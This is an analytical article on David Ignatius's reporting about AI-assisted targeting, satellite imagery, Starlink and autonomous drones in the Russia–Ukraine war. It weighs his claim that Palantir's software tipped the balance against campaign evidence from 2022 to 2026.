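# David Ignatius on Ukraine as a laboratory for AI-enabled warfare

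## What did David Ignatius see of the targeting system in Ukraine?

David Ignatius is an American journalist who writes about foreign affairs and intelligence for *The Washington Post*. According to the Aspen Security Forum's page *David Ignatius*, he joined the newspaper in 1986 and began his column in 1998. Earlier he had covered the CIA, the State Department and the Middle East for *The Wall Street Journal*, and he has written twelve spy novels. He was still writing for the Post in November 2026, when RealClearPolitics linked to his column of the 19th under the heading *Ukraine, Russia and the Need for De-Escalation*.

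Since 2022 Ignatius has reported on the software, satellites and drones Ukraine uses to fight Russia, and on the war as a laboratory for AI-enabled warfare. His best-known work on the subject is a two-part report, *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine* (December 19, 2022) and *A "Good" War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk* (December 20, 2022). The report is about algorithmic warfare, which uses software, including AI, to turn sensor data into decisions about where and how to strike.

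Ignatius reached Kyiv at a hopeful time for Ukraine. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. By the autumn, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Ukraine's Dilemma* (2026), Ukrainian forces had taken back half of the territory lost in the initial assault. They had just recaptured Kherson in the south. Around Bakhmut in the east, the two armies faced each other from trenches a few hundred yards apart. Russian drones were hitting civilian targets in Odessa.

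Two earlier columns lead up to the December report. In early May 2022, in a column reprinted as *The Reason Russia Is Losing On the Electronic Battlefield*, Ignatius asked why Russia had failed to dominate electronic warfare, which involves jamming, deceiving or intercepting an enemy's signals. Part of his answer was that Russian soldiers gave away their positions by calling on Ukrainian cellphone networks when their own communications equipment broke down. He also cautioned that Russia's big, static jamming systems had worked well in Donbas in 2014 and might do so again. On 21 June, *How Russia's vaunted cyber capabilities were frustrated in Ukraine* reported that Microsoft, which had spent $239 million on aid to Ukraine, and Google were defending Ukrainian networks alongside Western intelligence agencies and Ukraine's own engineers. In December he described a similar partnership working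 on targeting.

### The demonstration in Kyiv

In Kyiv, Ignatius watched a Ukrainian technician demonstrate the system on a laptop, using software from Palantir, an American data-software company that began with counterterrorism tools for the CIA. Two Ukrainian officers took part under the assumed names Stepan and Lesya. Both had worked with computers before the war, Stepan as a software designer for a retail company. Palantir was fairly new to the city. *THE WAR LAB* describes how its chief executive, Alex Karp, crossed the Polish border on foot on 1 June 2022 and told President Volodymyr Zelensky the next day that he was ready to open a Kyiv office. Karp also approved the demonstration, which affects how much a reader should trust what it showed.

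Ignatius, a visiting journalist, saw a demonstration of the system rather than a live operation. The screen showed digital maps of the Bakhmut front, overlaid with intelligence mostly from commercial satellites. One click brought up thermal images of Russian and Ukrainian artillery fire. Another brought up a picture, uploaded by a Ukrainian spy, of a Russian tank marked with a "Z" behind a picket fence. Ignatius wrote that officers in a working operations centre could then have picked a weapon and attacked, but he did not witness those steps.

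Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the full sequence of finding a target, choosing a weapon, striking, and checking the result. The tank behind the fence is a convenient example.

The chain starts with different kinds of evidence. The spy's picture shows that a tank stood in a certain yard at a certain hour, but tanks move. A later satellite image might show an object of the right size in the same place, and a thermal image might show that a gun had just fired nearby. The software puts all of this on one map so that an officer can compare it. A TIME writer who watched another Palantir demonstration in London in 2023 learned why the company uses software for this. Intercepted signals are good for identifying something and satellite images for locating it, but matching the two would mean comparing thousands of images with thousands of hours of intercepted communications, which no person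 could do.

Ignatius wrote that the officers could then use a targeting program to select a missile, an artillery piece or an armed drone. According to TIME, the platform searches for weapons with the right range and capacity for the target and suggests the best one available, which the user has to confirm. A person therefore decides whether to fire. Ignatius also wrote that this was "not an automated battlefield", and Palantir's strategists told TIME's writer that they had no interest in turning the tool into an autonomous agent.

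How much that confirmation means depends partly on how long the officer has to make it. In the London account, the strike comes no more than two or three minutes after the algorithms start looking for a target, whereas older methods might have taken six hours. Those numbers come from a visit to the company's offices, not from timings at the front. If they are right, an officer has very little time to question what the screen shows.

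After the strike, a drone can film the spot. The battle damage assessment, which is the check of what the weapon hit and how badly, then goes back into the system. The tank may be burning, or it may have already been a wreck before the strike. Ignatius wrote that these results strengthen the predictive models. As in ordinary machine learning, each checked result is another labelled example, and developers can retrain a model on such examples so that it repeats fewer of its mistakes. Ignatius gave no figures for how much this had improved the models.

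### The larger system outside Ukraine

Ignatius described a laptop system in Kyiv and a far bigger version that Ukraine's NATO partners ran on the same Palantir platform from a command post outside the country. The Kyiv system used a limited set of sensors and AI tools, some of them Ukrainian, partly because classification rules kept secret data out of it. At the command post, the allies could combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. Advisers used AI to analyse the sensor data and work out where each side's forces were and which weapons would be most effective, then sent precise enemy locations to Ukrainian commanders in the field. This let the allies share a position without handing over the secret image or intercept behind it.

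Ignatius did not name this command post or report visiting it, but he wrote in his second column that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had moved its forward headquarters to Wiesbaden, Germany, just after the invasion. According to a later New York Times investigation, summarised by the news agency BGNES in *US Intelligence Underlies Ukrainian Military Successes*, the Ukrainian general Mykhailo Zabrodsky found coalition officers working in makeshift offices in a former sports hall at the allied garrison. They were organising the first Western deliveries of M777 artillery. The corps commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Donahue, offered Zabrodsky a partnership in intelligence, planning and technology. This supports what Ignatius wrote about the centre's existence and purpose, but it is not evidence of how well the software worked.

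Ignatius called it "a near certainty" that Ukrainian forces who hit a Russian command node or supply depot had received its location this way. He inferred this and gave no count of strikes to support it.

Ukraine depended on the allied command post for secret intelligence, but some satellite images reached its troops without passing through the post. David Gauthier directed commercial operations at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American satellite imagery and mapping agency, when Russia invaded. In CSIS's *Space and Data Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* (2025), he recalled that the agency's analysts wanted to blend commercial images with secret sources and send reports through NATO. They had not thought of giving Ukrainian forces the raw images. Gauthier arranged for the private companies to deliver these directly, and front-line units decided how to use them.

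### Satellites over Kherson

Ukraine had little space infrastructure of its own and relied heavily on what companies would supply, according to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*. Palantir's MetaConstellation tool shows which commercial satellite data exist for an area and lets users request more, which soldiers can do from a handheld tablet. Maxar, Airbus, ICEYE and Capella are among the firms that sell the images. According to TIME, the software schedules a suitable combination of satellites over the chosen place. It can also run algorithms at the source, so that users download only the images in which the algorithms find something of value.

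The satellites carry different sensors:

- **Optical** satellites take what amount to photographs. These show trenches, vehicles and buildings and are the easiest to read, but the camera needs daylight and a clear sky.
- **Synthetic aperture radar** sends out radio pulses and builds a picture from the echoes it collects as the satellite moves along its orbit. It works at night and through cloud.
- **Thermal** sensors record heat. Ignatius noted that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration sells simple thermal images meant for detecting fires, and that these also register artillery explosions. The heat shows that something fired or burned at a place, and another sensor has to show what it was.

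Satellite radar images almost did not reach the troops. Gauthier said that the NGA at first thought they would be too difficult for the troops to interpret, although a convoy of Russian vehicles is easy to see in a radar image. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked the satellite companies for radar images in early March 2022. Gauthier considered them the ideal source because of the spring cloud and Russian movements at night. He also described the collection of radio signals, which Ignatius left out of his list. The company HawkEye 360 picked up these signals from orbit and mapped GPS interference in near real time, which showed Ukrainian forces where someone was jamming.

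Ignatius used Kherson to show the scale of the coverage. By Palantir's estimate, roughly 40 commercial satellites pass over the area in 24 hours, an average of one every 36 minutes. The passes are unevenly spaced because operators put many optical satellites on orbits that cross a given place at about the same time of day, when the light suits the cameras. TIME's writer calls the gaps between passes "blind intervals" and says MetaConstellation can find them, which would be useful to an army that wants to move unobserved.

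Cloud and sensor type also affect how often satellites can take a usable picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 40 satellites carry optical cameras and 10 carry radar, and that half of the optical ones pass in the dark. On a clear day, 25 passes could yield a usable picture, one every 58 minutes on average. Under thick cloud, only the 10 radar passes count, and the average gap grows to two hours and 24 minutes, long enough for a tank to travel a long way. A well-timed pass also yields nothing if the satellite is pointing somewhere else.

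Ignatius wrote that Palantir normally bought from fewer than a dozen satellite vendors but could draw on 306 commercial satellites able to resolve 3.3 metres. That is the worldwide total, not the number watching Kherson. A tank's hull is about seven metres long and less than four wide, so at this resolution it fills roughly two pixels by one. An analyst might notice an object in a field but could not identify it as a tank. For that, Ukraine needed a sharper satellite, a drone, or an observer on the ground.

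The pool of satellite imagery has since grown. SLDinfo's *Ukraine as a Kill Web Laboratory* (2026) describes Aquila, an initiative that combines the national satellites of more than a dozen NATO members and sends their images quickly to Ukrainian targeting cells. Japan has decided to add radar images from its iQPS satellites.

### Starlink, Delta and eVorog

Gun crews need communications to receive target locations, and Ukraine's military had relied heavily on Viasat, an American commercial satellite network. On the first day of the invasion, a Russian operation used malware to disable tens of thousands of Viasat terminals, which then needed factory repair, according to the Atlantic Council. Van Son recounts in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* that two days into the invasion, Minister Fedorov wrote to Elon Musk on Twitter to ask for Starlink, the satellite internet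 service of Musk's company SpaceX.

Soldiers use Starlink, which supplies no pictures of the battlefield itself, to upload what they have found and download targets. It also let companies send satellite images straight to the front. Its dishes are about 23 inches wide and easy to move, so they are much harder to find and destroy than a cellphone tower. Foreign Policy's *How Elon Musk's Starlink Got Battle-Tested in Ukraine* reported more than 10,000 terminals in the country by the spring of 2022. Aerorozvidka, one of Ukraine's most lethal drone units, could strike Russian forces only because it had Starlink, according to Scientific American's *How Technology Companies Are Shaping the Ukraine Conflict*. Ignatius put the network at roughly 2,500 satellites and Van Son at over 3,200, a difference that may reflect SpaceX's continuing launches. The service also left Ukraine dependent on the decisions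 of one businessman, a danger Ignatius raised in his second column.

Delta is a battlefield mapping system that Fedorov listed for Ignatius among the tools Ukraine had created itself. He said it held real-time data for military planning. Later sources describe it in more detail. According to the Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision*, Delta has an interactive map with layers that soldiers can switch on and off to see friendly and enemy forces, targets, trenches, anti-tank barriers and electronic warfare stations, and a companion display, Vezha, shows live drone video. Defense One (2025) reports that Delta also uses AI to sort material ranging from satellite images to cellphone clips, and stores proposed targets for strike units. Ignatius reported none of these details in 2022, and some of the features may be newer than his visit.

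Civilians also supplied information to the system through eVorog ("e-enemy"), a chatbot for reporting Russian troops and equipment they had seen. Fedorov told Ignatius that it had received 453,000 reports since the war began, or about 1,500 a day. This figure counts messages received, and nobody has said how many led to a target. Giorgi Tskhakaia, an adviser at Fedorov's ministry, said at the CSIS event that developers had built the chatbot in several days. It was especially valuable early in the war, when Ukraine had few drones for reconnaissance. The "Army of Drones" that Fedorov described to Ignatius in December 2022 had 200 aircraft, all for reconnaissance.

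It is harder to divide the credit between Ukrainian and foreign tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that in February 2022 Ukraine's military lacked its own software and hardware for real-time information dominance, so it accepted help from private companies. But Kropyva, a Ukrainian program, dates from 2014. An officer enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and Kropyva calculates the distance and direction of fire and assigns the target to the nearest battery or launcher. Ukraine evidently had good tools for individual steps of the kill chain. The foreign companies added much more data and the ability to combine many sources at once.

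### Where the tools came from

In his second column, Ignatius traced the American side of the system to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Palantir developed its platform to help the CIA combine data held in separate compartments. In 2018, when Gen. Mark Milley was its chief of staff, the US Army began working with Palantir and other companies on Army Vantage, a programme to combine its own many separate stores of records. Vantage dealt with readiness rather than targets. Commanders wanted to know which units could fight, what experience their soldiers had and how much ammunition was available. Palantir's technicians showed Ignatius an unclassified version, and he reported that it took seconds to answer questions that had once taken weeks.

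Image recognition came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. The project was meant to produce algorithms that could pick out a Russian T-72 tank in drone footage, much as facial recognition picks out a face. Developers train such a model on many labelled pictures until it can estimate the probability that a new picture contains the object. Google was the leading contractor at first, but it withdrew after its engineers protested in 2018 against writing targeting algorithms. Palantir then became the Pentagon's partner, according to Fortune (2023).

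By late 2022 the NGA supervised Maven. A technology executive told Ignatius that companies competed to build the most accurate models for detecting weapons, and that the government chose a new set every month. Frequent replacement makes sense because recognition depends heavily on the setting. A model that finds a T-72 in a swampy field may miss the same tank under snowy fir trees. Ignatius considered the monthly turnover "a revolution in itself" for a Pentagon that usually buys weapons to last 30 years. He gave no error rates, and his account of the competition rests on that one executive. Ukraine's newer AI-assisted drones still have difficulty with recognition. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that trees still cause errors and that the algorithms sometimes mistake a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check what the software has locked on to.

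The Army tried out algorithmic warfare in its own units before Ukraine needed it, starting with the 82nd Airborne Division, which Donahue commanded in 2020. The division belonged to the XVIII Airborne Corps, then under Lt. Gen. Michael Kurilla, and the two generals worked with Palantir and other companies on how the Army could use data better. By the time Russia invaded, Donahue commanded the corps, and he made the offer of partnership to Zabrodsky. Kurilla later headed Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, and used it as another test bed for new technology.

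## Did the software tip the balance of the war?

From what he saw in Kyiv, Ignatius drew a conclusion about the whole war. His argument in the first December 2022 column has five premises:

1. Ukraine knew where Russian forces were, because it could combine commercial satellite data, reports from the ground and allied intelligence.
2. It could hit those forces with accurate long-range fire.
3. It checked each strike and used the result to improve the system.
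4. Russia could not match this. Its army had tried commercial satellite data and video from cheap Chinese drones, but had trouble sharing them between units, and it could not connect to Starlink.
5. Ukrainians were determined to fight. The Afghan army had cracked because it lacked that motivation, he argued, while Syrian Kurdish fighters had both the will and American help, and defeated the Islamic State.

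Ignatius concluded that Ukraine had "the upper hand" in the technological contest and that the Russians "probably cannot win this war". The headline claim that the algorithm "tipped the balance" goes further than most of the text, which describes the software as "a big reason" for Ukraine's success.

Ignatius's main American source, Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that tenacity, will and the latest technology together gave Ukraine "a decisive advantage". Fedorov wrote that the electronic kill chain had been "especially useful" in liberating the Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv regions. Lesya, one of the two officers at the demonstration, called the Russian army inflexible and said that every Ukrainian battalion travelled with its own software developer. Palantir supplied the demonstration and the satellite estimates. These sources knew the system well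 but also had reasons to praise it. Milley had led the Army when it began working with Palantir, and Fedorov was promoting Ukraine as a place to develop military technology.

Their claims differ in strength. Saying the software helped means Ukraine would have done worse without it, saying it was necessary means Ukraine would have failed without it, and saying it was decisive means it explains Ukraine's success better than the other things that changed at the same time. Fedorov claimed that it helped when he called it "especially useful". Milley called a combination decisive, and technology was only one part of it. The headline is true only if the software itself was decisive.

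### The campaigns of 2022

The Kyiv region does not fit well on Fedorov's list, because very little of the system that Ignatius described can have been in place when Ukraine saved Kyiv. By the end of March 2022 the Kremlin had realised that it could not take the capital. Karp met Zelensky on 2 June, and *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) dates the start of Palantir's work with the Ukrainian government to that summer. *Ukraine's secret weapon* (Grylls, 2024) reported that the company had already been helping before the meeting, after an introduction from Western allies, but gave no starting date. According to Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief at the time, the allied coordination centre took shape only in April (*Zaluzhnyi reveals details of Wiesbaden HQ in Ukraine's war effort*, The Kyiv Independent, 2025). Fedorov may have been thinking of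 Ukrainian tools such as Delta.

Artillery accounted for much of Ukraine's success there, according to Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. Russia had a 12-to-1 advantage in forces north of the city, but it had planned for a quick seizure and had no alternative plan when that failed. Two Ukrainian artillery brigades blunted the attack with massed fire. Zabrodskyi and his colleagues could not publish the Ukrainian General Staff data they used, and they ask readers to treat the study as testimony, not scholarship. Zabrodskyi, the lead author, is the general to whom Donahue offered a partnership in Wiesbaden. He could hardly have described a secret command post in print, so the study may understate what the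 allies' intelligence contributed.

The fighting in the Donbas that spring and summer shows that good intelligence can do little for an army short of shells. The allied centre was already at work, but by June Russia was firing ten times as much artillery as Ukraine. In July, *Ukraine at War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022) found that Russian electronic warfare was preventing Ukraine from completing the kill chain fast enough to destroy Russian guns. Zabrodskyi and colleagues concluded that Ukraine took the initiative only when its long-range weapons began to threaten Russian supplies.

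The best known of these weapons was HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher for satellite-guided rockets, which Ukraine received in June. Russia's supply system depended on large ammunition depots, and the rockets blew up many of them. This sharply reduced the number of shells Russian guns could fire each day, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How the Battle for the Donbas Shaped Ukraine's Success* (2022).

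HIMARS could be a rival explanation to Ignatius's, but the rockets also support his case. A guided rocket flies to the coordinates its crew enters, so strikes on depots required good location data. Those data may not have had to pass through Palantir's software, because a big depot can stay in one place for weeks and an analyst may be able to find it in an ordinary satellite picture. Software that matches many sources in minutes should matter more against targets that move.

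#### Kharkiv

In September, Ukraine broke through in the Kharkiv region and retook nearly all of it, including Izium. The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes this mainly to Russian losses in the Donbas. Most Russian battalion groups were probably below half strength by May, and by September units in the Kharkiv region had barely a fifth of their intended troops. A captured tank crewman said he was a sailor who had worked at a naval munitions store. Kyiv had also talked at length about a coming offensive in Kherson, which drew Russian troops south, according to an assessment in the Kyiv Post. Ukraine attacked near Balakliya, where mobilised men from occupied Luhansk reportedly held the front line with Russian riot police behind them.

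A week before this attack, several Telegram channels run by Russian fighters and war correspondents reported a Ukrainian build-up near Balakliya. Russian commanders did little about it, probably because the political leadership would not allow a retreat and the army had no reserves to send. Better data-sharing would not have solved either problem.

Still, independent evidence supports the premise that Russia was bad at sharing data. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that Russian forces could not combine information quickly and that their reporting culture rewarded dishonesty. The weakness was not universal. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* cites Ukrainian artillery officers who said that Russian fire against their guns was very fast and accurate when the Russians used radar and drones together.

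#### Kherson

Ignatius chose Kherson as his main example. He wrote that Ukraine knew where the Russians were moving and could strike them accurately from a distance. But the offensive took more than two months, and Ukraine did not break through until October. Russia had placed some of its better troops there, behind several lines of defence.

Those troops had the Dnipro at their backs, and their supplies came over bridges, ferries and a dam within range of Ukrainian rockets. Any army in that position would have been in trouble against an enemy with accurate rockets and a map of the crossings. When the Russians withdrew in November, they got most of their equipment across the river without heavy losses, which is hard to reconcile with a system that let Ukraine track their movements and strike at will. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that the effect of HIMARS levelled off after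 about two months because the Russians moved their supply hubs out of range, hardened their command posts and set out decoys.

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, estimated in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that Ukrainian guns, with drones finding many of their targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds over the first year and a half of the war. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle regards this as a slow and fairly steady improvement since 1914. His estimate assumes that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, and it relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count. It also averages guided weapons with many ordinary shells. A rocket that destroys a depot may kill few people but stop guns firing for days, so the average could hide a large effect from a few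 well-chosen strikes.

There is good evidence that targeting intelligence helped Ukraine in 2022. The intelligence was probably necessary for the strikes on depots and command posts. The case that software was decisive is much weaker, since Ukraine held Kyiv largely without this system and the shortage of Russian troops explains most of what happened at Kharkiv.

### The same tools in 2023

In May 2023, Russian forces took Bakhmut, the front that Ignatius had seen on the laptop. The TIME writer who watched Palantir's London demonstration suggested that Russia might never have got its heavy weapons to Bakhmut if Ukraine had had the full system from the beginning. Even in mid-2023, Ukraine lacked aviation, long-range missiles and ready access to the most secret intelligence. This defence of the software concedes that the result also depended on aircraft and missiles. It is also hard to test,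 because one can blame almost any defeat on a missing component. Still, the loss of Bakhmut doesn't show that the software was useless, since without it Ukraine might have lost the city sooner or suffered heavier losses.

The counteroffensive that summer is a better test, because Ukraine could prepare for it and had been using the tools for about a year. RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* describes the original plan. Twelve armoured and mechanised brigades were to break through along 30 kilometres of front, isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days and then push south towards Melitopol. If they moved fast enough, they would have to defeat only six Russian regiments.

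Targeting software could have fixed very little of what went wrong. The first attacks failed, and Russia could fight with all 105,000 troops it had in the sector. Ukraine's partners had spent four months deciding what to send, so only part of the equipment arrived in time and the new brigades had too little training on it. Ukraine also spread its forces over several lines of attack. Its planners hoped that a sudden blow would make the Russians break, as they had around Kharkiv.

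Russia also knew exactly where the offensive would come and roughly when. Ukraine had so few properly equipped brigades that Russia needed to follow only a handful of units. RUSI found that software-defined systems were critical to keeping Ukrainian forces competitive, but that Russia could interfere with them through electronic warfare. Russia eventually found ways to counter Excalibur guided artillery shells and the rockets fired by HIMARS. Russian units were also changing their methods, so the fourth premise of Ignatius's argument was becoming less true. Watling and Reynolds report in *Stormbreak* that these units had spread out their jammers, begun to use app-based command tools and come to rely more on precise fire.

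Ukraine had the software, the satellites and the will to fight in both years, but it advanced quickly in September 2022 and hardly at all in the summer of 2023, so the software was not enough to produce a victory. Much of the difference came from the Russian army, which by 2023 had more men, prepared defences and better jamming.

Ignatius's forecast has held up better than the headline, partly because it is modest. Russia aimed to subjugate the Ukrainian state and had not done so by the end of 2023. But Ignatius also wrote that a motivated partner like Ukraine could win with Western technology, and he never defined winning. A Ukrainian victory looked much less likely a year later. In January 2024, his own newspaper published *How the best chance to win the Ukraine war was lost* (Trofimov, 2024).

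In December 2022, the Foreign Policy Research Institute made a more cautious forecast, which was closer to what happened. It thought Ukraine had the long-term advantage, but warned that further offensives would be harder, that gains might be small and come with heavy losses, and that ammunition might matter more than anything else in 2023.

Ignatius's claim could still be partly right. Responsible Statecraft calls access to American satellites and Starlink "a decisive advantage" for Ukraine, and argues that the new technologies favour whichever side is defending. If so, they could help explain both why Russia failed to conquer Ukraine and why Ukraine could not drive Russia out.

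### What later reporting found in Wiesbaden

On 29 March 2025, The New York Times published a year-long investigation by Adam Entous into the partnership between Ukraine and the United States. In The Spectator, Evans described the partnership as a covert collaboration involving commanders at the highest level. According to The Kyiv Independent, the investigation revealed an American-led group in Wiesbaden called Task Force Dragon, where American and Ukrainian officers chose targets together every day. They used satellite images, intercepted communications and electronic signals to locate Russian forces, some of them inside Russia, and passed the coordinates to Ukraine's military. Ten days after the investigation appeared, Zaluzhnyi publicly called the Wiesbaden headquarters a "secret weapon".

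This confirms what Ignatius had reported about the allied command post more than two years earlier.

The later accounts give people and planning a larger role than Ignatius did. Zaluzhnyi said that the headquarters ran war games, forecast what Ukraine would need and sent its requests to Washington and European capitals. The headquarters became critical in the summer of 2022, when Western partners were questioning whether some of the weapons Kyiv wanted would be useful. If joint planning brought howitzers and rockets to the front sooner, that may have mattered more than any gain in targeting speed, and the headquarters could have been decisive even if its software was not. Shared data also did not settle arguments over strategy. The Times found that in 2023 the push towards Melitopol lost out to the campaign around Bakhmut.

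Donahue's corps brought AI tools to this work. *Building the Tech Coalition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Much less is public about how the technology performed in the war. The corps and CSET also studied the war's first year with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which published *Wizard Warfare* (2025). The team wrote three papers, and the one on what Ukraine's experience with technology means for the United States is classified.

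### Palantir's control of access

Palantir had a strong interest in how its role in the war was portrayed. It gave Ukraine its software for free, and Bergengruen reported that it was keen to show what its products could do and to shed its reputation as a secretive spy contractor. An investor told her that at one European defence conference nobody would look at a product unless it had been "Tested in Ukraine". In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) call the war a marketing opportunity for such firms. They note that Palantir's claim to drive most of the targeting in Ukraine has little independent verification, and they find the strategic value of these data systems hard to determine.

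Ignatius depended on Palantir for much of what he saw, beginning with the demonstration that Karp approved. Fifteen months later, Ignatius (2024) wrote in *How Ukraine's Tech Army Is Taking the Fight To Russia* that he had travelled to Kyiv with a Palantir team and that one of the company's engineers had shown him a simulated drone attack. In January 2026 he went again, with the Palantir executive Louis Mosley, and wrote that the Post had paid his share of the cost. He disclosed the company's role each time. Readers can therefore allow for a possible bias, but they cannot learn from the disclosures what the company did not show him, such as a failed strike, the system's error rate, or a comparison between units with and without the software.

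Within days of the first column's publication, the economist Alvin Roth wrote in a blog post, *The market for battlefield intelligence* (2022), that it "reads partly like an ad from Palantir". He still recommended it for its account of how much battlefield data an army can now buy from commercial suppliers.

Without Ignatius's access, the public would probably have learned much later about the allied command post and the use of MetaConstellation. He also covered criticism of Palantir, reporting that its biggest funder was Peter Thiel, a supporter of Donald Trump, that immigration authorities had used its software to track undocumented immigrants, and that some of its own employees had protested. In his second column, he wrote that "the digital battlefield has not supplanted the real one," and he opened the column in a muddy practice trench in Britain, where Ukrainian recruits were training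 for the front.

The critics Ignatius cited worried about privacy, politics and the power of private companies. None of them doubted that the software worked as well as Palantir said, though some people in the Pentagon would have. In November 2022, Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told a defence conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much" in Ukraine, and predicted that they would try to take the credit.

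## How did his account change as drones multiplied and Russia adapted?

By the spring of 2024, Ignatius was writing less about how Ukraine found its targets and more about how its drones could reach them. In the column from his trip with the Palantir team, he described a simulated attack from "Launch Site Alpha", near Kherson, on "Target Site Oscar" in occupied Crimea. The software used signals from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space to map the Russian defences in three dimensions. Air-defence systems appeared as cylinders miles wide and thousands of feet high, and jammers as jagged fences. The map also included wind, weather and tall buildings. An engineer pressed a key, and the simulated drone curved around two air-defence zones, zigzagged through the jammers and hit its target.

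Ignatius did not explain how the program chose this route. A common method is to divide the map into small cells, score each cell by its danger, and search for the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct flight of 150 kilometres crosses two air-defence zones, each of which shoots down half the drones that enter. Only a quarter arrive. A detour of 220 kilometres that crosses only the edge of each zone, at a 10% risk each time, gets 81% of them through, provided they can fly that far. The plan is only as good as the latest signals, though. A jammer that the Russians keep switched off emits no signal to detect, and a mobile launcher can move after the drone has taken off.

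Giorgi Tskhakaia, the adviser at Fedorov's ministry, told Ignatius that an army that did not know how to get around air defences and jammers would lose most or all of its drones. He said that each side had nearly 3,000 drones in the air on any given day, and that the number of Ukrainian drone companies had grown from seven to nearly 300 in 18 months. Francisco Serra-Martins of Terminal Autonomy, one of the new companies, was building 3,000 small wooden attack drones a month in converted furniture factories and hoped to cut their price from about $2,000 to $1,000.

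These drones gave Ukraine some freedom from its allies, which it had depended on in 2022 for secret intelligence and guided rockets. By March 2024 its own long-range drones had hit 12 Russian refineries, according to Ukrainian intelligence officials. Reuters calculated that such attacks had shut about 14% of Russia's refining capacity. Zelensky told Ignatius that American officials' reaction to the attacks "was not positive".

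In the column, Ignatius also dropped a premise of his 2022 argument, that Russia could not match Ukraine's use of technology. He wrote that Russia, after a slow start, was "proving nearly as adept at innovation as Ukraine". A Palantir engineer told him that the technology changed every few months as each side countered the other's latest move.

### Why jamming favours autonomous drones

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by live video, so the drone normally needs a radio link all the way to the target. A jammer drowns out that link with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300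 metres. The pilot therefore loses control just before the drone reaches its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even on a clear link, the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

Ukrainian companies responded by automating the last part of the flight. The pilot still flies the drone to the area and chooses a target on the screen. A small onboard computer then follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. The computer steers the drone for only a short stretch, since a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 250 metres in about nine seconds. Long-range drones can lose satellite navigation to jamming for much of the journey, but they can use a camera to work out their position from the ground below. In 2024 Ignatius reported that half a dozen companies in Ukraine were perfecting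 AI navigation of this kind and making it cheap enough for thousands of drones.

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%, so for the best pilots guidance would only about double the rate. These figures come from people who make or use the equipment, not from a controlled trial. A drone also counts as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may still miss the weakest part of a tank.

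AI-enhanced drones were still rare when Ignatius wrote his 2024 column. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones it built. CSIS found that no system on the battlefield was fully autonomous and that people still made the decision to attack.

Autonomy is only one answer to jamming. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, April 27–May 4, 2026* reports that Hezbollah has copied them, with a range of about 20 kilometres. Other drones use satellite links. In January 2026 Russian drones were using Starlink to attack Ukrainian supply routes far behind the front, until SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that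 the block was already hurting Russia's long-range attacks but would probably not end the campaign. Russian units were also using mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another, and larger drones that carry smaller ones.

Russia has also automated some of its targeting. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, reports that Russia's Lancet attack drones use smuggled Nvidia computer modules to do this. By mid-2024 Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, though this figure, like many of Ukraine's, comes from a combatant. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment judged that Ukraine was ahead in some areas and Russia in others. Soon afterwards Zaluzhnyi, by then ambassador in London, said that the Russians were "moving faster technologically". Ignatius's description of Russia as "nearly as adept" now seems, if anything, to overstate Ukraine's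 lead slightly.

### Spiderweb and the covert war

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases across Russia with small quadcopters smuggled into the country in containers on trucks. The attack, called Operation Spiderweb, had taken 18 months to prepare. The drones took off deep inside Russia, so they did not have to cross the defences that the Palantir software was designed to avoid.

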